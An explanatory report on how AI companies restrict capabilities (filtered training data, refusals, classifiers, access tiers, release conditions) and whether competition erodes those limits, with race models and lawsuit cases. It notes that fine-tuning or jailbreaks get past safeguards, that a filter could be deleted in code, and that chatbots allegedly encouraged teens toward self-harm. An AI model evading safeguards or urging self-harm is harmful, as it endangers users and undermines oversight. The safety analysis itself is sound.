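# Market pressure on deliberate capability restrictions in AI products

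## What capability restrictions are and how they are removed

Claude, an AI model that Anthropic sells as a chatbot and as a service for software developers, does not name the people in photographs. If a user uploads a picture of a president at a lectern, Claude describes the suit and the flags but does not name the president. Anthropic's developer guide *Vision* lists this among Claude's limitations and refers to the company's usage policy. Similar models can often recognise famous faces. OpenAI tested how well its early image-reading model GPT-4V identified celebrities, politicians and private individuals, and then steered the model to refuse such requests, which it did more than 98% of the time.

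This is a capability restriction, a deliberate limit on what a product does, although its maker could offer more. Anthropic's guide also lists weaknesses that nobody chose. Claude counts large numbers of small objects only roughly, and it cannot tell whether an AI system made an image. A rough check is to ask whether the limit would vanish if the company changed its mind. The limit on faces would, but the one on counting would not. The check does not settle every case. According to the guide, Claude "is not designed to" interpret complex scans such as CTs, which could describe a weakness, a choice, or a weakness that Anthropic has chosen not to fix.

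A legal ban differs from both because it takes the decision away from the company. In 2026 the European Union banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider has built in adequate safeguards, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Union* entry. From that date, a company whose image generator blocks such images in Europe is complying with a law. In 2025, the same block was a voluntary restriction, meaning one that no law or binding order required.

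A market can act directly only on voluntary restrictions. A rival can sell what one company withholds, customers can complain or leave, and people who download a model can remove its limits. Some observers expect competition to weaken restrictions over time. Others expect restrictions to last where they protect the seller, or think that most loosening corrects limits that were too tight. The disagreement arises because a restriction can cut legitimate use by more than it cuts misuse, a problem that *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

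How easily a restriction can be removed depends a good deal on where developers apply it. They can do so at five points: the training data, the model's trained behaviour, separate software around the model, the terms of access, and the decision to release the model.

### Training data left out

A developer can remove texts on a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology relevant to biological weapons. A keyword search cleared more than 90% of the documents, and the researchers either dropped the rest or used a small AI classifier to check them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

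The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about the missing subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so the protection weakens once a model can search the web.

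Data filtering seems to work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With filtering, their largest models needed roughly 7,000 times more computing in training to reach a given level in medicine.

An outsider who wants to restore the capability therefore needs relevant text, computing power, some skill and the model itself. Outsiders can get the model if it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters (the numbers, or weights, that determine its behaviour). The seller may be able to restore the capability much more easily, because if it has kept a version trained without the restriction, it can switch to that version without a new training run. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material on cyberattacks from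 the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, but also trained a version without the cuts. In Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, the version without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the gain since K3, and general progress in coding presumably accounts for much of the rest.

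### Trained refusals

A refusal is a trained behaviour in which a model declines a request. The developer gives the model example requests paired with the answers it should produce, including some refusals, and adjusts the weights until the model follows the pattern. This training leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that describes fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around underlying abilities that survive it. They report that a few hundred steps or fewer of further fine-tuning consistently undo existing safeguards of this type in open-weight models.

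The seller can change a refusal with another round of training. It already does such training for new versions, so the change would probably add little cost and take a matter of weeks. A customer who reaches the model only over the internet cannot change the weights and has to find a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its restrictions. This can take little effort. Skilled attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. But a jailbreak lifts the restrictions only for people who know it, and the seller can block it later.

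### Safety classifiers and fallback

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the main model, that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags. A developer may see the same label, "refusal", whether the classifier blocked the request or the main model refused it, according to an Anthropic billing guide.

The simplest kind of classifier turns an exchange into one number. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a version that takes the main model's internal activity, represented as a list of numbers ψ, and computes p = σ(Wᵀψ + b). Training sets the weights W and the constant b, and the function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A higher p means the exchange more closely resembles the harmful examples from training. The operator picks a threshold, and the system blocks any exchange that scores above it.

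Harmful requests are hard to separate from harmless ones because a security engineer testing a company's own network may type the same words as an attacker. If the operator lowers the classifier's threshold, the classifier misses fewer harmful requests but flags more harmless ones (false positives). Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests a "safety margin" and says that the company made it much larger than before for Claude Fable 5, the public version of its most capable model at the time. A wider margin also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a user slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that were probably harmless anyway.

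For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four classes:

- prohibited use, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk dual use, such as breaking into a system to test its defences
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems
- benign use, such as debugging

Anthropic aims to block the top two categories and allow the bottom one. The margin mainly affects low-risk dual-use requests, a large fraction of which Anthropic blocks even though it does not consider them very worrying. It also blocks some benign work.

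A seller can cut false positives by raising the threshold for refusal, which lets more harmful requests through, or by building a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The difference matters when judging an announcement that a product now refuses less. Cunningham and colleagues took the second approach. Their system screens every exchange with a lightweight check and passes suspicious ones to a second check that uses more computing, so a false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing but does not cause a refusal. The finished system blocked 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. Protection also improved. Hired attackers spent over 1,700 hours on the new system and found no universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole class of harmful requests.

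The groups overlap more in some subjects than in others. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier that caught 94.8% of nuclear weapons questions with no false positives in a preliminary test. The test used only a few hundred artificial prompts, too few to reveal an error rate of one in two thousand. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a much cruder start in biology, where the company blocked almost all questions at launch.

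Fallback softens such a block by sending a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. In Anthropic's own apps, the switch is automatic unless the user turns it off, and a notice names the model that answered, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. The classifiers also read files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. Developers have to turn fallback on themselves. Anthropic offers no fallback for attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, which it blocks outright. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* also lists a category for requests that could help build competing AI models, so a restriction can protect a business as well as the public.

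A wide margin still causes problems for customers. Independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused or rerouted their prompts, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. The seller also needs more computing power, which Anthropic put at an extra 23.7% for its first generation of classifiers.

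The classifier is the easiest limit inside the product for the seller to adjust, because its threshold is a setting. Retraining takes longer, but in June 2026, after a US government order over a reported jailbreak, Anthropic trained and deployed a stricter classifier in under three weeks, accepting more false positives in routine coding. Outsiders need a jailbreak to get past the classifier if the seller runs the model, but they can leave it out if they run the model themselves. Anderljung and Hazell point out that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

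### Access terms

A company can also leave the model unchanged and limit who uses it and how much, through caps, tiers and vetting. Trusted access is the usual name for a programme that gives vetted customers capabilities withheld from the public. Through its Cyber Verification Program, for example, Anthropic offers its most capable models with fewer classifier blocks to security professionals who qualify. Two of the programme's tiers cap the number of approved users, one at 75 and the other at 25. Anthropic prohibits some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, in every tier.

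The seller can rewrite such terms in a day with almost no technical work. Vetting takes staff and time, so vetting more customers is slower than dropping the requirement. An outsider can get around the terms without technical skill by using a borrowed account or a convincing false identity, so the restriction is only as good as the identity check behind it. When the June 2026 order barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and suspended both models for everyone.

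### Conditions on release

Finally, a developer can restrict capabilities when it decides whether to release a model. Several developers have published safety frameworks, which set rules for testing models and for when the company will withhold or delay them. Under Anthropic's framework as it stood in 2025, models above a certain level of danger needed safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question".

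Only the company can remove a condition of this kind, either by amending the framework or by judging that the model meets the condition. Neither takes long, and the main downside is damage to the company's reputation. The company can also relax the condition less visibly by replacing it with a limit elsewhere. Anthropic explains that it would have held Fable 5 back for weeks or months without the very broad biology classifier. The strict classifier allowed an earlier launch, and the company could then loosen it in its own time.

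A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights once they have been downloaded. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying users on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November, which left it under two weeks to change or cancel that release.

### Four kinds of change

"The company dropped its restriction" can describe different events. Anthropic would remove Claude's limit on naming people in photographs if it let Claude name anyone in any picture. It would narrow the limit if it let Claude name heads of state and film stars but not private people. It could also let Claude give names only to vetted users, such as approved news agencies. And a user could find a prompt that makes Claude name someone even though Anthropic's policy hasn't changed.

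In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The change narrowed the restriction so that questions about lab results and symptoms now go through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back. How much protection was lost depends on whether the classifier got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or merely became more permissive. Anthropic attributes the change to better discrimination and says it verified that the new version still generally catches harmful requests, though this is an assurance rather than a measured rate. For professional biologists, the company instead chose a verification programme for life-science organisations. Counting both moves as "loosening", and adding open models that users have altered, gives a large total that is a poor measure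 of what sellers gave up.

### Telling whether the market caused a change

Even when a company has clearly removed a restriction, market pressure may not be the cause. Four kinds of evidence can help identify the cause: the timing of the change relative to a rival's move, the company's stated reason, its internal documents, and what comparable firms did without the same pressure.

Timing is the easiest evidence of market pressure to establish, but it is also the easiest to read too much into, because large AI companies release models so often that almost any change follows some rival's launch within a month. Timing is stronger evidence when the change copies the specific thing a rival had just offered, or when the company had earlier announced the opposite plan. It can also suggest a cause other than the market. Anthropic's stricter classifier of June 2026, for example, followed a government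 order, so competition isn't needed to explain it.

Companies' stated reasons for removing a restriction are likely to understate competitive pressure. A company gains little by announcing that it dropped a safeguard because a competitor had none, and much more by describing the same step as a service to users. An admission of competitive pressure is therefore strong evidence, but a company's silence about rivals is only weak evidence that they played no part. In the August biology case, Anthropic cited false positives, said that refinement was part of the plan when it launched with broad blocks, and did not mention rivals. But it also wrote that it knew the blocks would frustrate legitimate users, and customer frustration is a form of market pressure.

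Internal documents could separate these explanations by showing whether managers were discussing lost sales or error rates. But they rarely become public, and those that do tend to come from lawsuits and leaks, which favour cases where something went wrong. Comparison with other firms is often the best substitute. If companies that faced no such rival or complaint made the same change at about the same time, a shared cause such as a better classifier or a new law is the more likely explanation. If only the companies that faced one made the change, the case for market pressure is much stronger. Unexposed firms are hard to find, however, because the leading developers all compete for many of the same customers.

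## The case that competition removes voluntary restrictions

On one view, a voluntary restriction lasts only until a rival sells a similar product without it. Customers who want the missing capability switch to the rival, and the company that kept the restriction loses revenue. Its managers then drop the restriction, whatever they privately think of it. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, as saying that all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives". He singled out Anthropic, which had just narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model.

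Some people inside the companies agree. In 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition stating that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that September, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

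Insiders know more than outsiders about why their companies act as they do, so these statements are some evidence. But they concern how fast companies build stronger models, which can change without any change in what a chatbot refuses. Companies also have a motive to blame their rivals, especially if they want rules that would bind those rivals too. The better argument that competition removes voluntary restrictions is based on the incentives themselves.

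### A two-firm game

Suppose two companies sell similar chatbots with the same restriction, and each earns 50. A company that drops the restriction alone takes 15 from its rival but bears an expected cost, L, from harm, lawsuits and lost trust. If both drop it, neither gains customers and each bears L. The table shows what one company earns in each case.

| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival drops the limit |
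|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the limit | 50 | 35 |
| Company drops the limit | 65 − L | 50 − L |

Suppose L is 5. If the rival keeps the limit, the company earns 60 by dropping it and 50 by keeping it. If the rival drops the limit, the company earns 45 by dropping it too and 35 by keeping it. Each company earns more by dropping the limit whatever the other does, so both drop it and earn 45 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

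If L is 20, dropping the limit brings in 45 instead of 50 when the rival keeps it, and 30 instead of 35 when the rival drops it, so keeping the limit is better whatever the rival does. The two choices bring in the same amount when L equals the customer gain of 15. The prediction that competition will remove restrictions in general therefore assumes that the customer gain usually exceeds L, but this could hold for some restrictions and not others, even within the same product.

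The two companies may also face different costs. If L is 5 for a start-up with little reputation to lose and 20 for an established firm, the start-up drops the limit and the established firm keeps it, because keeping it leaves the established firm with 35 rather than 30. The start-up's choice costs the established firm money but gives it no reason to follow. For one careless seller to lead others to drop their limits, its move must also raise the customer gain or lower L for them.

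L covers only the losses that the company bears. If dropping the limit does harm worth 40 and the company bears an eighth of it, L is 5. The company then drops the limit, and other people bear the remaining 35. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise states that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

### Why the customer gain may grow

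The game holds the customer gain at 15, but customers may have more reason to switch as models improve. The essayist Gwern argues this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* for one kind of restriction, limiting an AI to being a "tool". A tool AI only answers questions and leaves every action to people, while an "agent" AI takes actions itself. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested that very capable AI could be useful and much safer as a tool. His example was Google Maps, which proposes a route and leaves the driving to the user.

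Gwern's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in an automated trading system, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. A restriction that requires human review therefore slows work proportionally more as the AI gets faster. In a made-up example from office work, an AI needs nine hours for a job and a person needs one hour to check it, so dropping the check saves 10% of the time. Once the AI needs only six minutes, dropping the check makes the whole job eleven times as fast.

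The human check may also lose its value. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. As the programs improved, players increasingly lost through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. Where something similar happens in ordinary work, removing the restriction brings in customers and may also lower L.

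Gwern also argues that agents are more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiments to run. And since an agent can always decline to act and just answer, it should never do worse than a tool, provided it has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. A company that sells only tools would then fall behind on quality as well as speed.

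That last step compares only what the systems can do, but a buyer also has to consider what happens when an agent makes a mistake. Gwern accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". The argument seems strongest for limits that slow down ordinary work, such as a required human approval. It gives much less reason to expect developers to drop limits on content that few paying customers want, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, because faster models don't increase demand for that content.

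### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI could reduce precautions. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

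In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning, as opposed to letting a rival win, is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε, but only if this team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so it costs ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

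s = µ / (en)

If µ is at least *en*, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). This probability rises with enmity (*e*) and falls when µ is high, because skill then decides the race and skimping on safety brings little advantage. It also rises with the number of teams (*n*). A team with many rivals will probably not win, so its own precautions will probably not matter, but cutting them still brings the same advantage.

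More information usually makes matters worse. With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak has reason to gamble by taking fewer precautions. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes few precautions when its lead over the second team is small. More teams usually add risk, but when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams make the race safer because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that gamble. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

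The model fits a product market poorly in at least one respect. It assumes that the slightest lead wins everything, but a chatbot seller that comes second still has customers. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), lets luck affect who wins. It finds that publicly known capabilities are more dangerous than privately known ones only when small leads are highly decisive. In less decisive races, public knowledge tends to reduce the danger, because companies that discover they are far apart compete less.

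The result on the number of competing firms has held up better. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms in their model race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

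Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three companies during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a binding common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the probability falls to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Removing the prize for arriving first, before making any other change, closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule.

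These numbers depend heavily on Gan's inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the speed in that scenario, so the model assumes the race it is used to explain. With a 25% risk at full speed, removing the prize first closes 69% of the gap. The companies' payoffs also exclude sales to customers, so the results apply to decisions about delay and hardly at all to what a chatbot refuses.

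*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which even the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every company does not make them all careful, because the shared loss cancels out of each player's decision. A company that expects a rival to cause the disaster anyway faces the same loss whether or not it holds back, so only the prize affects its choice. This result depends on whether a company's restraint changes the probability of the disaster, which in turn depends on how its rivals respond.

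### When rivals can keep a limit together

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treated precautions as a problem of cooperation between companies that would all prefer to be careful. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Let *p* be the probability that a company assigns to its rival cooperating. The company should cooperate if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

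where *a* is its payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. Cooperation becomes more likely if companies trust each other more (a higher *p*), if *a* or *b* rises, or if *c* or *d* falls. A fine for unsafe products lowers both *c* and *d*, for example.

In the two-firm game above, dropping the limit gains 15 − L whatever the rival does, so the choice doesn't depend on *p* and trust makes no difference. Trust matters if the loss from dropping a limit depends on who else has dropped it. Suppose a company that moves alone loses 20, because regulators and journalists single it out, but loses only 10 if its rival has moved too. Keeping the limit is now best if the rival keeps it (50 against 45), and dropping it is best if the rival drops it (40 against 35). Each company keeps the limit as long as it thinks the rival is more likely than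 not to do the same.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. A restriction in such a market could last for years and then disappear within weeks of one company dropping it, with no change in what customers want. The rapid collapse would not show that the restriction had been bound to fail.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a blog post of August 2026, applies the same idea to the race for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In its model, winning the race has a payoff of W, losing has a payoff of −W, a disaster has a payoff of −D, and the winner causes a disaster with probability *q*. If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone gets (1 − *q*)W − *q*D, which is above 0 only if *q* is below W/(W + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the cut-off is 10%. Above that, neither side gains by building if it is sure the other will not.

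Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed continuously and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on λ, a measure of the disaster risk that the firms would face in an all-out race:

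- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot sustain a safe pace together.
- If λ lies between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and holding back are stable.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, holding back is stable and all-out racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with λ = 0.9, between them, where both firms would be better off holding back. But a leader that slows down against a rival that never does earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. This difference of only about 1.5% is enough to keep the leader racing.

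Two companies in a prisoner's dilemma can sustain a restriction if they expect to compete for a long time. In the two-firm game with L = 5, if each company keeps the limit until the other drops it, then drops it for good, the first to drop it earns an extra 10 in the first quarter and loses 5 in every later quarter. Dropping it first is worthwhile only if the company values next quarter's profit at less than two-thirds of this quarter's, which would be unusually impatient. Even if the rival took a year to notice, it would be worthwhile only if the company discounted profits by more than about 10% a quarter.

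The prospects are worse if the companies think the contest may soon end. If one of them could gain an irreversible lead, the threat of later retaliation loses its force. Askell and colleagues make this point about very rapid progress, which makes the situation more like a game the companies play only once. They also warn that their analysis assumes a first-mover advantage, which often doesn't exist because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

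Rivals must also notice the change before they can retaliate. Anyone with an account can check whether a chatbot now names people in photographs. A small change to a classifier's threshold is much harder to detect from outside, and a rival could easily mistake a better classifier for a more permissive one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longer a firm's progress stays hidden, the larger the lead it can build before its rival can respond, which makes a safe pace harder to sustain. Askell and colleagues add that companies can invest in safety to different degrees, may fail to foresee the effects of investing too little, and may disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement.

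Outside inspection can reduce this problem. Askell and colleagues compare two self-regulation schemes in the United States, the chemical industry's Responsible Care and the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose sanctions. This oversight means the scheme is not purely voluntary. An agreement among AI companies to withhold a feature could also raise reasonable antitrust concerns. Askell and colleagues note that a price war is a collective action problem for the companies in it but benefits their customers. A contest to remove restrictions could also benefit customers if those restrictions mostly block harmless requests.

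There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such games. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one in which two players run competing companies. In each round, a safe choice advances a company by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5, but unsafe choices raise the risk that the company loses everything at the end. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This suggests that companies trailing the leader may be the first to drop a restriction. But boards and lawyers may restrain a company in ways that don't apply to players in an experiment. The game also leaves out harm to outsiders, since the risk falls on the player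 who takes it.

### Who feels the harm

Drug companies still take precautions even though getting a medicine to market early is worth a great deal, which suggests that competition doesn't generally erode precautions. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of safety failures. In the two-firm game, this corresponds to a high L. Askell and colleagues expected these forces to be weaker in AI, where buyers struggle to judge how safe a system is and much of the harm falls on people who never bought it. In facial recognition, their example, a company that would prefer to prevent misuse may still find safeguards unprofitable if nobody can hold it liable, and Microsoft asked for regulation of the technology partly for this reason.

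Competition can instead increase investment in safety when the harm reaches the seller. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each accident loses the agency money or damages its reputation. An agency that prevents accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The AI supplier may invest too little, because the agencies keep part of the benefit.

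Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety work never makes the model less useful. That assumption fits work such as reducing a chatbot's wrong answers about refunds. But a capability restriction withholds something that at least some customers want, so a seller that keeps one has to make up for the lost sales.

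## The case that restrictions last when they protect the seller

A company that drops a restriction may win customers, but it may also have to pay people its product has hurt, or lose its card payments, insurance cover, investors or staff. These losses make up L in the two-firm game. On this view, L is often large enough to keep a restriction in place, and the fragile restrictions are those a company could drop without harming itself.

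### Injured users

The best-documented case is Character.AI, an app on which people chat with AI versions of real and fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had been having sexualised conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Two families in Texas also sued, alleging that a chatbot encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. SoftwareSeni's *Character AI Lawsuits 2026* reports that in 2025 a federal court in Florida declined to dismiss Garcia's claims of negligence and product liability. Although the ruling did not decide who was at fault, it meant Character.AI could no longer count on judges to dismiss such cases early.

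In October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. Until then it limited their chats, at first to two hours a day. It also introduced age checks. Nolan reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (2025) that the company cited questions from regulators and said it was going further than its peers. Its decision is evidence that companies don't only match their rivals.

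The restriction shut out a large group. State attorneys general later cited 2.1 million US accounts whose holders had declared themselves under 18, according to Rijo's *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026). Revenue still peaked at $5.3 million a month in August 2026. Character.AI had begun selling advertising only in mid-2025 and had increased its marketing, so the figures don't show how much revenue the restriction cost, but they do suggest that the company could restrict minors and still grow.

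In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed in principle to settle several of the cases. The court filings contained no admission of liability, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). Kentucky sued Character.AI the same week. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first of its kind by a state.

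Restrictions can also help a company defend itself in court. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, accuses OpenAI's ChatGPT of acting as a "suicide coach". OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that ChatGPT refused many of Raine's questions about self-harm and directed him to crisis lines or trusted people more than 100 times, according to *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. A company whose chatbot never refused could not make that argument. AEI expects more lawsuits because many law firms are building practices around them.

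### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In court it blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

The lawsuits were only part of why Character.AI failed. From January to August 2026, it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on employees, or about $9.5 million a month. Its best month brought in $5.3 million, more than $4 million short of that average before any legal fees. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company's own filings describe the business as unsustainable even without the legal problems.

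Character.AI was losing $8–9 million a month and needed outside funding, but lawsuits and regulators scared investors away, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026), which draws on the chief executive's sworn declaration. Possible liability can therefore hurt a company long before a court orders it to pay anything.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. The sale excludes the accounts of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026.

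### Payment processors and app stores

Civitai is a website for sharing image-generating models and making pictures with them. In 2025 it came under pressure from payment processors, the firms that handle card payments for merchants. It banned content depicting incest, self-harm and several fetishes, and it stopped users from earning money with images of real people, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers*.

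The processor dropped Civitai despite its new rules. Card payments stopped on 23 May, so users could no longer buy the site's currency or start new memberships, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Civitai told its users that the rules had "opened some doors" but that it was still outside the processors' "comfort zone". It kept the rules because dropping them would have ended its talks with other processors.

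Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people on the day card payments stopped. According to Maiberg's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (2025), the company attributed the ban partly to new laws in the United States and Europe, so payment pressure was not the only cause.

A rival could not easily profit by allowing what Civitai had banned, because the rival needed card payments too. Tensor.Art, a similar site, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Companies that would otherwise drop a restriction may all keep it when they depend on the same supplier. App stores have similar power over phone apps. Apple's rules exclude pornographic apps, so a chatbot company that allows explicit content risks having its app removed from the App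 Store.

Restrictions that last because they protect the seller are not necessarily well chosen. In August 2025, responding to a dispute about computer games, Mastercard said that it allows all lawful purchases and requires merchants to block unlawful ones (Mastercard's *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content*). Some of the fetish content that Civitai banned was presumably lawful. Processors may be stricter than the card networks because a small merchant brings them little revenue and a scandal could cost them a lot.

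### Insurers and business customers

Insurers could reward restrictions by charging careful companies less. So far, many have tried to avoid the risk instead. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a business's general liability policy. More insurers have since asked state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). WR Berkley, a large insurer, proposed excluding any claim resulting from any use of AI, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Other policies may still cover some losses. For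 example, cyber or property insurance may pay when an AI failure interrupts a business, according to *AEye on Coverage* (2026) by the law firm Jones Day.

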